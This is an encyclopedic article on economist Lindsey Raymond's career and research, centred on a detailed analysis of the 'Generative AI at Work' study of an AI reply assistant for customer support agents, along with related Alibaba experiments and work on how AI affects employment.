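# Lindsey Raymond: career and research on AI at work

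## Training, posts and collaborators

Lindsey Raymond is an American economist who studies how algorithms affect workers, firms and markets. She is an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), jointly in economics and computer science. Most economists know her through *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which measured the effect of generative AI in a real workplace. It followed 5,172 customer support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more customer problems per hour on average. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues posted a first version in April 2023, economists had many forecasts about generative AI and jobs but very little evidence from people doing their ordinary work.

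Raymond's output is small and recent. As of June 2026, RePEc, a free index of economics research, had counted 275 citations to her work, and only two of her papers had ten or more citations.

### Education and posts

Raymond earned a BA in economics with honours from Yale in 2012. Robert Shiller, who later shared a Nobel prize for research on asset prices, advised her there, according to her Stanford HAI student profile. She then worked as a software engineer at Kensho Technologies, an AI and machine learning startup, before starting a doctorate at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Her CV lists fellowship support from MIT Sloan between 2019 and 2023, and an affiliation with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab from 2019 onwards.

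During her doctorate, Raymond was a staff economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president on economic policy, from 2021 to 2022. She then worked as a research assistant to Heidi Williams, an economist who studies innovation, in 2022–2023. She finished her PhD in 2024 and joined Microsoft Research that July as a postdoctoral researcher in its Economics and Computation group. Her MIT post began in 2026. According to her MIT Economics page, it is joint between Economics, EECS (the department of electrical engineering and computer science) and the Schwarzman College of Computing.

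In 2025 Raymond also became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow, in a programme run by the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Her project, as described in the funder's profile of her, is broader than anything she has published so far. It concerns the balance between labour and capital, and how AI may redistribute work across firms and countries. She plans to combine theory with experiments and new data, and to build tools for measuring who has adopted AI.

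Published biographies disagree about where Lindsey Raymond was to go after her postdoc. Microsoft's page on her lists Harvard Business School, but the notice for her 2024 webinar *Generative AI at Work* at the Luohan Academy, a research institute in China, lists MIT. The Harvard plan evidently changed, and MIT now lists her on its faculty.

Sources also disagree about her doctorate. Schmidt Sciences and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page on Lindsey Raymond both list a "PhD in Economics", and RePEc lists MIT's economics department. Her CV and MIT's thesis record name the Sloan School of Management, and the thesis filename includes "PhD-Management". MIT's record should take precedence. Her research is still in economics, and business schools train many economists.

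### The US–EU study of AI and the workforce

Her CV lists two policy papers from around the time of her White House service. One is the 2022 *Economic Report of the President*, the Council's yearly volume. The other is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Future of Workforces* (2022), a joint study by the Council and the European Commission. The US and EU had promised the study in September 2021, at the first meeting of the US–EU Trade and Technology Council.

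The study is an official document that lists no authors, and its cover carries a disclaimer that the views in it do not necessarily represent the positions of the United States, the European Union or its member states. The text does not show which passages, if any, Raymond wrote, so it would be a mistake to quote the study as her opinion.

The paper argues that AI can take over tasks that earlier software could not. Earlier software automated routine work, because programmers could write down the rules. Much human skill was hard to automate this way because it rests on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down. AI learns from examples rather than written rules, so it can also do non-routine work, including highly paid work. The paper also reports that only 3.2% of US firms used AI between 2016 and 2018, though those firms employed 12.6% of workers, and that researchers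 had found no detectable effect on employment at the level of whole occupations.

Two case studies follow, one on hiring and one on warehousing. For the hiring study, Council staff held six interviews in the summer of 2022, with four firms, an industry group and an academic. Nearly everyone they interviewed worried that algorithms would spread bias through the hiring process, and everyone believed, to some degree, that well-designed algorithms could reduce it. The warehousing study describes software that directs and monitors workers, and finds that companies were developing warehouse technology partly to replace labour.

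The recommendations come under three heads:

- pay for training and job transition services for the workers whom AI disrupts most;
- use research funding, public purchasing and incentives to favour AI that augments workers over AI that replaces them;
- give regulators the expertise and access to check that algorithms in hiring and management are transparent and fair.

*A high-level view of the impact of AI on the workforce*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, notes that the study is not a "deep dive into public policy" on either side of the Atlantic. That seems fair, since the study is mostly a survey of other people's research. It came out on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nearly all of its evidence concerns older kinds of AI.

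### Advisers and co-authors

The same survey draws on research by three of the four economists on Raymond's thesis committee. Her CV lists the committee as Sendhil Mullainathan (chair), Danielle Li, Erik Brynjolfsson and Scott Stern. MIT's thesis record names only Li and Mullainathan as advisers, while the older Stanford HAI profile names Brynjolfsson and Stern. These lists are compatible, because a thesis record need not name every committee member, and the Stanford profile, which describes her as a PhD candidate, may predate Li and Mullainathan taking over as her main advisers.

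Mullainathan studies what machine learning can add to human decisions and how it goes wrong. He and other economists and computer scientists used New York City data to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, according to the White House study. He also worked on a study of a health-care algorithm that underestimated some patients' needs because it used past spending to measure illness. Raymond's CV lists no joint paper with him, but her thesis is also concerned throughout with how an algorithm's design shapes its effects.

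Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has spent much of his career measuring what digital technology contributes to the economy. In one project, he estimated how much consumers value free services such as Facebook, a benefit that standard national accounts largely miss. In another, he examined which tasks in each occupation machine learning could perform. He co-wrote *Generative AI at Work* with Raymond.

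Li is Raymond's closest collaborator and the only co-author on both of her joint studies. A professor at MIT Sloan, she studies how organisations judge people and ideas, from job applicants to research proposals. Peter Bergman, an economist who works mostly on education, is the third author of the hiring study. Stern, also at MIT Sloan, studies innovation and has no joint paper with Raymond. He and two co-authors argued that machine learning may matter most as a new method of invention, much as the microscope opened up new fields of biology.

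### The thesis and the three studies

All three of Raymond's main studies are chapters in her thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Algorithms, Markets, and Organizations* (2024). The first chapter shows how digital housing records drew investors who used algorithms into the US housing market, and how prices and ownership then changed. The second shows that a firm interviews better and more diverse candidates when its hiring algorithm sometimes picks people whose quality is uncertain, to learn about them. The third is the customer support study.

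*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) is the oldest of these papers. It came out as a working paper when Raymond was early in her doctorate, and a journal published it six years later. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025), on housing, is the only one she wrote alone. She dates its first draft to December 2023, and it had not appeared in a journal as of its latest revision in August 2025.

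| Subject | Source | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | April 2023 | *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025, vol. 140, issue 2, pp. 889–942 |
| Hiring | Li and colleagues | 2020 | *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026, vol. 93, issue 2, pp. 1200–1240 |
| House-buying | Raymond | December 2023 | Working paper, August 2025 |

The details above are more reliable for citing these papers than those in Raymond's CV, which she last updated in May 2025. The CV lists *Generative AI at Work* in issue 3, ending on page 944, and gives only the provisional page numbers that the journal assigned to the hiring study before printing.

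The main customer support result also differs by version. The thesis and the 2023 working paper report an average productivity gain of 14%, and the journal article reports 15%.

### Work in progress

Raymond's CV lists two further projects without drafts. She is studying generative AI, worker productivity and mental health with Frank Schilbach, an MIT economist who works on psychology and poverty. She is also studying generative AI and skill development in developing countries with the economist Garima Sharma. Both projects would extend the customer support study. In 2024, she and Evan Soltas, another economist, won a research grant from the J-PAL Science for Progress programme.

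Neither project seems to have produced public results yet. The newest working paper in RePEc's list for Lindsey Rebecca Raymond is the August 2025 housing study, and in June 2026 the index still showed her research as spanning 2020 to 2025. But RePEc can lag. It listed one journal article for her when the hiring study had already become her second.

### Difference-in-differences and staggered rollout

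A researcher measuring the effect of a new tool has to estimate what would have happened without it. Difference-in-differences, a standard way to do this, compares the change in a group that got the tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not.

Ana and Ben are invented support agents. In April, neither has an AI assistant, and Ana solves 2.0 customer problems an hour while Ben solves 2.2. Ana gets the assistant in May. In June, she solves 2.6 an hour, and Ben, still without it, solves 2.4.

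Ana has improved by 0.6, but it would be wrong to credit all of that to the assistant. Ben improved too, by 0.2, perhaps because customers had easier problems in June. Nor does it help to compare the two agents in June alone, since Ana started out behind. The method subtracts Ben's change from Ana's:

(2.6 − 2.0) − (2.4 − 2.2) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

The estimated effect is 0.4 extra problems solved per hour. With thousands of agents and many months, economists usually get the same kind of comparison from a regression:

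*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *β* *D*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the output of agent *i* in month *t*, *α*ᵢ is that agent's usual level, and *γ*ₜ is the effect of whatever affected everybody that month. *D*ᵢₜ equals 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, *β* is the effect the researcher wants to know, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the leftover variation. For Ana and Ben, *β* is exactly 0.4.

The calculation assumes that without the assistant, Ana's output would have risen by the same 0.2 as Ben's. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. No one can observe it directly, but researchers can check whether the two outputs moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven. The estimate would be too high if managers gave the tool first to agents who were about to improve anyway. It would be too low if Ben picked up better phrases by listening to Ana, because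 his output would then include some of the tool's effect.

Companies often introduce a tool in waves, which economists call a staggered rollout, and seldom withhold it from half their staff for good. Suppose Ben gets the assistant in July. Until then he is a comparison for Ana, and from July onwards agents who are still waiting can be the comparison for both. Everyone in this design eventually gets the tool, which is an advantage because the comparison group then consists of people the company also chose, only later.

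It can also mislead, because Ana may still be improving in July as she learns to use the assistant well. A researcher who then measures Ben's gain against Ana's will subtract her improvement from his and understate the tool's effect on him. The simple regression above can make such comparisons without the researcher noticing, so newer methods compare only against people who have not yet had the tool.

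## How an AI assistant changed support agents' output

*Generative AI at Work* is based on a staggered rollout of this kind in the support operation of a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the company only "the data firm", though a language-model prompt in their appendix includes the phrase "the Intuit customer support team".

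The study's records cover 3 million text chats by 5,172 agents between September 2019 and June 2021. Of these, 1.2 million came from 1,636 agents who already had the AI assistant. Nearly nine in ten agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and many worked for outsourcing companies. The agents all did much the same job, answering small business owners' questions about things like payroll, taxes and logins. Chats went to whichever agent was free. They lasted 40 minutes on average, and much of that time was spent working out what was wrong.

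Industry estimates suggest that 60% of support agents leave each year, and this company considered anyone with more than six months in the job "very experienced".

### The tool and its rollout

An outside AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. The company fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on a large set of past support chats. Labels on each chat recorded whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The company also gave extra weight to chats by agents whom the support firm rated as top performers, hoping the model would learn some of their tacit knowledge, such as when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. A further round of training favoured replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

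During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant pages in the firm's internal documentation. Only the agent saw these suggestions, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. When the model had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

Agents had to attend a three-hour online training session before they could use the assistant. Only two employees of the AI company ran these sessions, and both had other full-time duties. The support firm had also capped its spending on the assistant, because generative AI was expensive and largely untested in 2020. Once the firm had used up its licences, a new agent could get one only when somebody else left.

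After a small pilot in August 2020, most of the rollout took place that autumn and winter. In the average team, 5% of active agents had the assistant in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021. Managers chose who went to which session. According to the AI company's staff, managers mainly wanted to avoid long waits for customers, so they sent members of the same team at different times. As a result, two people on one team could do the same work in the same month, one with the assistant and one without. About 3,500 agents never got the assistant during the study and are also in the comparison group.

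### The average gain

The study's main measure is resolutions per hour, the number of customer problems an agent solves in an hour. Agents who got the assistant averaged 2.0 beforehand and 2.5 afterwards. Part of that raw rise of 0.5 is ordinary improvement with practice, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a term for time in the job to the difference-in-differences regression from the previous section:

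*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *τ*ₘ + *β* *D*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is resolutions per hour, and the new term, *τ*ₘ, accounts for how output typically changes with *m* months in the job. The other symbols mean the same as before, so *β* is still the effect of the assistant.

The controls matter a good deal. If the regression accounts only for month and location, the estimated gain is 0.47 resolutions per hour. It falls to 0.37 with agent effects and to 0.30 with tenure effects as well. Agents who later got the tool had averaged 1.97 before they had it, so the headline result is:

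0.30 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 15%

The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 12% to 19%. The gain appeared in the first month after agents got access, grew a little in the second, and then held steady until the data ended at about five months.

With the assistant, agents resolved more chats per hour, almost entirely because they handled more chats. Before they had it, they handled about 2.4 chats per hour and resolved 82% of them, or 1.97 resolutions per hour. With it, they handled 0.37 more chats per hour, a rise of 15%. The share they resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

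Agents handled more chats per hour partly by finishing each one sooner. The average chat, which had taken 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter. But this alone would let an agent handle only about 9% more chats per hour, so the rest of the increase probably came from running more chats at once. Customer satisfaction barely changed. The firm measured it with a net promoter score, the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not, which stayed at about 80.

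The outsourcing companies did not consistently record whether agents had solved the customer's problem. The main result, the 15% figure, is therefore based on 12,295 monthly observations of agents, while the figures for chat length and chats per hour are based on 21,839.

### Who gained most

To compare agents by skill, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked them against others at the same employer on speed, share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction. They averaged these ranks over three months and split the agents into fifths by their average rank just before they got the AI assistant. They also grouped agents by time in the job.

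| Group when the agent got access | Extra resolutions per hour |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by skill | 0.53 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Under 1 month in the job | 0.71 |
| 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Over 12 months | 0.03 (not significant) |

Output rose 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents, with no measurable gain among the most skilled fifth. The three middle skill groups gained similar amounts. Agents with 7–12 months in the job, whom the firm considered very experienced, gained almost as much as those with one or two months. These results do not fit very well with the common summary that AI helps novices and not experts.

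Some of the 0.71 for the newest agents may be ordinary learning. New agents improve quickly whatever tools they have, and the regression by time in the job accounts for skill but leaves out the tenure term, *τ*ₘ.

While still a graduate student, Raymond told Marketplace, a US business radio programme, that the most experienced workers saw "no to even small negative effects", while the less experienced and least productive saw "on average 30 to 35% improvements in productivity", according to MIT News. In an interview that Spokane Public Radio (2023) carried, she said "the newest workers have the most to gain" because the AI learns from examples of good human conversations, and the best workers already do what it suggests.

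The same pattern appears when agents are followed from their first month. All groups started at around 1.8 resolutions per hour. Agents who never had the assistant took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached that level in two months and were resolving more than three problems an hour after five. A third group, who got it in their fifth month, improved slowly until then, like the agents who never had it, and much faster afterwards. These curves are simple averages without the regression's controls, and with such high turnover, the agents still there in month ten may differ from those who had left. But turnover alone doesn't easily explain why the third group began improving faster just as it got the tool.

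The most skilled agents handled slightly more chats per hour with the assistant, but they resolved a smaller share of them and received lower customer ratings. Both declines were small but statistically significant, and agents with more than a year in the job showed similar ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the AI's suggestions may distract good agents or tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one, though they did not test either explanation directly. If the second is right, it would also be a problem for the tool, because the AI company kept using top agents' chats as training data.

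### Why the versions give different percentages

The 2023 working paper reports a 14% increase in resolutions per hour and the published article reports 15%, but both percentages are based on the same estimated increase of 0.30. The authors seem to have divided it by different averages. The earlier figure, 13.8% before rounding, is consistent with dividing by an average of about 2.18 across all observations in the regression, including those from agents who already had the assistant. The later figure uses 1.97, the average for treated agents before they had access, which is a better baseline because the assistant had not yet affected it.

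The 34% in the 2023 version is the gain for the lowest fifth of agents by skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured it in logarithms and found an effect of 0.29, which corresponds to a rise of about 34%. In the later version, they measured the same group's gain directly in resolutions per hour and got 36%. That version's introduction also gives 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers in general. All three figures come from the same rollout but are calculated differently.

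### How well the result holds up

Managers chose who got the assistant, which could bias the comparison. They seem to have favoured stronger agents, since those who eventually got it were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never did. The agent effects remove any constant gap like this, but not differences in how fast agents were already improving.

Managers might have favoured some agents over others when giving out the assistant, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects output only by changing who gets access. They chose the date when anyone on an agent's team first got the assistant, because that date depended more on training schedules and time zones than on managers' preferences for particular agents. The method first predicts each agent's access from that date, then measures how output changes with predicted access.

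The result was a gain of 0.55 resolutions per hour, nearly twice the main estimate, which makes it less likely that favouritism inflated the 15%. The effects on chat length and chats per hour hardly changed. The difference came from the share of problems resolved, which now rose by 7.4 percentage points. It is not clear why this method gives a much larger effect on that share. The teams that started early may have been improving for other reasons, such as better coaching, in which case 0.55 is too high.

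In the August 2020 pilot, the firm randomly gave the assistant to about half of roughly 50 workers. The researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 treated agents they could identify, the only people with access that month, with all the agents who did not yet have the tool. They estimated a gain of 0.20 resolutions per hour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.37. This agrees with the main result, but the sample is small and the comparison is no longer truly randomised.

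The researchers also tried four of the newer methods for analyzing staggered rollouts. The estimated gains ranged from 0.22 to 0.58 resolutions per hour, or roughly 11% to 29% of the 1.97 base, and three of the four were well above the main estimate. So there is good evidence that the assistant raised average output at this firm, but much weaker evidence that the increase was 15%.

Mean reversion could also explain part of the difference in results by skill. Some agents land in the bottom fifth partly through bad luck and would recover without any new tool, while lucky agents at the top would slip back. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the output of the bottom, middle and top thirds before and after agents got access to the assistant. Output rose in all three groups, including the top third, where mean reversion alone would have lowered it.

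This makes it unlikely that mean reversion explains the whole pattern, though it could still account for part of the bottom fifth's 36% gain. The check covers only resolutions per hour, not the share of problems resolved or customer ratings, where the best agents got worse. Both of those measures went into the skill ranking, so luck alone would be expected to produce some decline among top agents.

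### A randomised experiment at Alibaba

A later experiment in China avoids the problem of managers choosing who gets the tool. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied support agents at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Two of the six authors work for Alibaba. The company took 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job and randomly gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks in January and February 2024. The other 3,045 worked without it. Together, the two groups handled about 2.56 million chats during the experiment.

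The work was quicker and more standardised than at the software firm. Customers wanted refunds, exchanges or news of a late parcel, and the average chat took under eight minutes. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, suggested what the problem was and how to solve it, but only in the opening stage of a chat. Agents used its suggestions in about 22% of chats.

Access to the assistant cut the time taken to identify the problem by 8.2%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about six seconds. Customer ratings rose slightly, by 0.042 points from an average of 3.46 on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. These effects are averages over all agents with access, including those who rarely used the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimated that using it in every chat, rather than in none, would shorten chats by 4.2%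 and raise ratings by 0.184 points.

To measure whether agents had solved the problem, Ni and colleagues looked at how often customers came back about the same issue within three days. This happened after 38% of chats, and the assistant made no detectable difference. They point out that Alibaba's rules limit which solutions an agent may offer, and that the assistant did not change those rules. At the software firm, the average share of problems resolved also barely changed. Agents there resolved more problems per hour by working faster, and Alibaba's much shorter chats left less time to save.

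There is less evidence from other workplaces. Ni and colleagues summarise one other field study, by Zhang and Narayandas (2026). In that study, AI suggestions made agents respond faster and improved customers' mood in online chats, and less experienced agents again gained more.

At Alibaba, too, the weakest agents gained the most and the best did worse. Ni and colleagues split agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. With access to the assistant, ratings rose by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and fell by 0.28 points in the highest. The top agents' customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back to support within three days.

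The sizes of the rating changes look doubtful because they are hard to reconcile with the overall result. The simple average across the five groups is about 0.16 points, roughly four times the overall gain of 0.042, if the fourth group's change, which was not significant, is counted as zero. Agents worked different numbers of days, which could explain some of the gap. Mean reversion could also explain some of it, since the bottom group's ratings would tend to rise and the top group's to fall as luck in the earlier ratings evened out. Comparing treated top agents only with untreated top agents should cancel this effect, but the mismatch suggests that some may remain.

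The rise in repeat contacts is less open to this objection, because the ranking did not use them. Agents at Alibaba often have two or three chats open at once, and Ni and colleagues found that top agents spent longer in their other chats when they used the assistant. These agents also took 8.6% longer to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Over-reliance on the AI is an unlikely cause, since the top fifth used it in about 18% of chats, less than any other group, while the lowest fifth used it in 39%. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted routines that already worked well, though they call this evidence suggestive. This fits the "distraction" explanation from the software firm better than the idea that good agents became lazy. But even these top agents had less than a year in the job, so the experiment cannot show how the assistant affects veterans, who gained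 nothing at the software firm.

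## What support agents learned, and what the study says about jobs

The least skilled agents gained most from the assistant, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this is because the model passed on the best agents' tacit knowledge. The best agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, for example, which takes longer at first but wastes less time on the wrong problem. In slides for a talk Raymond gave on the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call such habits "tacit rules top performers apply but may not explicitly understand".

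Raymond gave the same explanation in a 2023 interview for *Unleashing productivity*, a podcast episode from Intercom, which sells customer support software. How the gains varied by skill fits this explanation, but it would also fit a tool that only saved slow agents some typing. Better evidence has to come from how agents used the advice and what they could do without it.

### Following the advice

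The AI company counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. By this measure, agents followed 38% of suggestions on average. They may often have been right to ignore the rest, since the model's suggestions could be wrong or irrelevant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues split agents into fifths by how much advice they followed in their first month with the tool. Productivity rose by about 10% in the fifth that followed least and by close to 25% in the fifth that followed most. But agents chose how much to follow, and keen agents might both take more advice and improve faster for unrelated reasons. The advice may also have happened to suit the agents who followed it, in which case pushing the others to follow it would not bring them a 25% gain.

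Raymond and her coauthors argue that if agents had been right to ignore the advice, they would have kept ignoring it. Instead, the third of agents who followed the smallest share of suggestions at the start, under 20%, followed considerably more by the fifth month. Agents with over a year in the job began by following 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those with under three months, and the gap closed within five months.

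This helps only a little. The most skilled agents increased their use of the advice as quickly as anyone, but it had no measurable effect on their output and slightly lowered the quality of their chats. So agents may follow more advice over time without benefiting from it.

### What happened when the assistant failed

Support agents could also follow good advice without learning from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which people learned less about a route from GPS directions than from a map. If agents relied on the assistant in the same way, their gains should have disappeared whenever it stopped working.

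The system sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed it, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

When the assistant was down, agents who had used it for only a month handled chats barely faster than before they had it. After three months, they were clearly faster even without its help. Only agents who had followed a lot of its advice early on improved in this way; those who had mostly ignored it did not, however long they had had access.

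One would expect this pattern if agents learn by trying out suggestions. An agent who never sends a more enthusiastic reply, or never stops to recap the problem, doesn't find out how customers react. The firm's ordinary coaching gave agents little chance to learn this way. Managers met each agent once a week and could review only a few chats. They often just pointed out a weak metric, such as a long handling time.

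The evidence is still weak. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The outages also did not affect agents at random, since some affected only people who logged in after the crash or who used a particular server. Compared with before the tool was introduced, chats were 15–25% shorter during outages but only 10–15% shorter when the tool was working. Taken literally, this means agents handled chats faster without the assistant than with it. A more likely explanation is that the chats during outages were different, perhaps simpler. The comparison also covers only the length of chats, because the data did not show whether the agent had solved the problem in each individual chat. The split between followers and non-followers has the same selection problem as before.

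Ni and colleagues found a loosely similar effect in a randomised experiment at Alibaba. Agents with the assistant also replied faster in the later stages of a chat, when the assistant was no longer active. But that could be because a good start left them with less to sort out.

### Rare problems and the wording of replies

If the assistant supplies knowledge that agents lack, it should help most with problems they seldom see. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Gemini, a Google language model, to sort the chats by topic. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and the assistant cut the average time on these by about 10%. The largest reduction, 14%, was on moderately rare problems (between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity). On the rarest tenth of chats, the reduction was 11%.

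Raymond and her coauthors explain that help with common problems adds little because even a new agent knows how to reset a password. On the rarest problems, such as applying an international tax treaty, the model may have seen too few examples. For problems in between, it had seen enough cases to be useful, but most agents had not. Although the differences are only a few percentage points, a second comparison supports this explanation. Among topics that were equally common overall, the assistant cut the time taken by 15% on those an agent had met least often and by 10% on those the agent had met most.

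The wording of replies changed too. To measure this, the authors used software that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers (a vector) representing its meaning. They then compared vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

Texts with the same meaning get a similarity score of 1, and unrelated texts get 0. Before the assistant arrived, chats by the same agent in different months scored 0.67, which shows roughly how high scores go in practice. Chats by high-skill and low-skill agents scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it, closing half the gap to 0.67. The low-skill agents' writing changed more, so they seem to have moved towards the top agents rather than the reverse.

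This is consistent with the spread of tacit knowledge, but some of the similarity is automatic, because two people who paste in sentences from the same model will produce more similar texts even if neither has learned anything. The topics customers raise may also have changed. The authors call the result only suggestive.

The same caution applies to fluency. Gemini scored the agents' English from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to understand and how closely it resembled that of a native speaker of American English. Most scores were already well above 4, and they rose further with the assistant, particularly among agents in the Philippines. Customers were certainly reading more fluent English, but the agents' own English may not have improved, because the scored text included sentences that the AI had written.

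### Customers, managers and turnover

Customers often swear at support agents or shout in capital letters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used another language model to rate the tone of customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average was 0.14, and the assistant raised it by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. The tone of the agents' own messages, which already averaged 0.89, hardly changed. More cheerful agents are therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement in customers' tone, and quicker or clearer help may explain more.

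The share of chats in which customers asked for a manager also fell by almost a quarter, from about 6%. The researchers counted requests because they had no data on how many chats actually went to a manager.

Customer satisfaction survey scores stayed flat despite both changes. In the Intercom interview, which came out soon after the first draft, Raymond mentioned "pretty big increases in customer satisfaction", but the published paper does not support that.

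Among agents with under six months in the job, the assistant was associated with a fall in attrition of about 10 percentage points, from a base of 25%. The authors warn that this figure is less reliable than their main results because an agent leaves only once, so they could not compare each agent with his or her own earlier record. If managers gave the assistant to people they expected to stay, the estimate would overstate the tool's effect on retention. That is a real possibility, since managers seem to have favoured stronger agents.

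### Fewer hours, higher targets

The study does not show how the assistant affected jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, how many people the firm wanted to employ, or the skills of the people it hired. They studied one firm over a fairly short period, and say their paper "is not designed to shed light on the aggregate employment or wage effects".

They do offer a rough calculation, that the firm could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. If output per hour rises by a fraction *g*, the hours needed for a fixed amount of work fall by:

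1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)

This comes to 12% using the 13.8% gain from the 2023 draft and 13% using the published 15%, so the authors may have kept the older figure.

A firm with high turnover could make such a cut without dismissing anyone, by not replacing agents who leave. If 60% leave each year, as industry estimates suggest, this would take about ten weeks.

The calculation assumes that customers ask for the same amount of help as before. Many people now avoid customer support because the waits are long and the service is poor, and better service might bring them back. Demand would have to rise by about 15% to keep total hours the same. The study does not show whether firms would hire more novices, now that novices are more productive, or invest in AI that replaces them.

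The assistant's effect on pay is just as uncertain. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of take-home pay. The managers believed the assistant had probably raised these bonuses, but added that firms commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them, which economists call a ratchet effect. If that happened, agents would end up working at the new pace for roughly the old pay.

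The best agents also have reason to complain, because their chats trained a model that helped their colleagues far more than it helped them, and the bonus scheme did not reward them for this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for training data, mainly because they are concerned about incentives. If top agents come to rely on the suggestions, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. This had not happened during the study. Agents who joined later, and so started with a newer version of the model, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones. One manager reported that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, which would be natural work to pay for.

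Raymond herself has said little about jobs. She told Intercom of the 35% gain among the least skilled agents: "You could imagine going down to a four-day workweek with those effects." Doing five days' work in four takes a 25% rise in output per hour, so the gain was large enough for the least skilled agents but not for the average agent. Employers would decide whether to shorten the week. Asked whether AI might one day carry out studies like hers, she answered, "Probably, yeah." She does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or regulation.

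### AI that answers customers itself

The assistant in the study only advised people. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment at Taobao, in which Alibaba tested an AI agent that talks to customers directly. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI agent while also handling chats of their own, and another 345 handled all their chats themselves. The AI agent took only standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of the total.

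It shortened those chats by 16.8%, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. A human had to take over about two-thirds of the AI agent's chats. This worked well, though it took longer, when the problem was too hard for the AI. But when the AI had already annoyed the customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats that a person had handled from the start, and more customers came back. Workers also sent fewer messages in these chats, as if they had given up on them.

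The workers' other chats improved slightly, probably because the workers could give them more attention. Across all chats, the system reduced the time taken by 3.2%, with no significant change in quality. Although the saving was small, Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

Lauren Lu, a co-author, says in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely". Her evidence is from 2024 and AI has improved much since then, so the experiment is a better guide to how customers and supervisors behave than to how much of the work AI could now do.

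### Employment since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson has since studied employment itself with other co-authors. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used mainly US payroll data up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22–25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

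*Generative AI at Work* found that new agents gained most from the AI tool, but those gains may not protect beginners' jobs. A tool that makes beginners more productive also lets a firm manage with fewer of them, and some firms may use AI to do the beginners' work outright. The payroll data fit the second explanation better, since the declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers.

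Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which suggests that such knowledge is hard for AI to copy. The support firm may be a special case because it had recorded millions of chats and labelled them by outcome, which put much of its agents' know-how in a form that a model could learn from.

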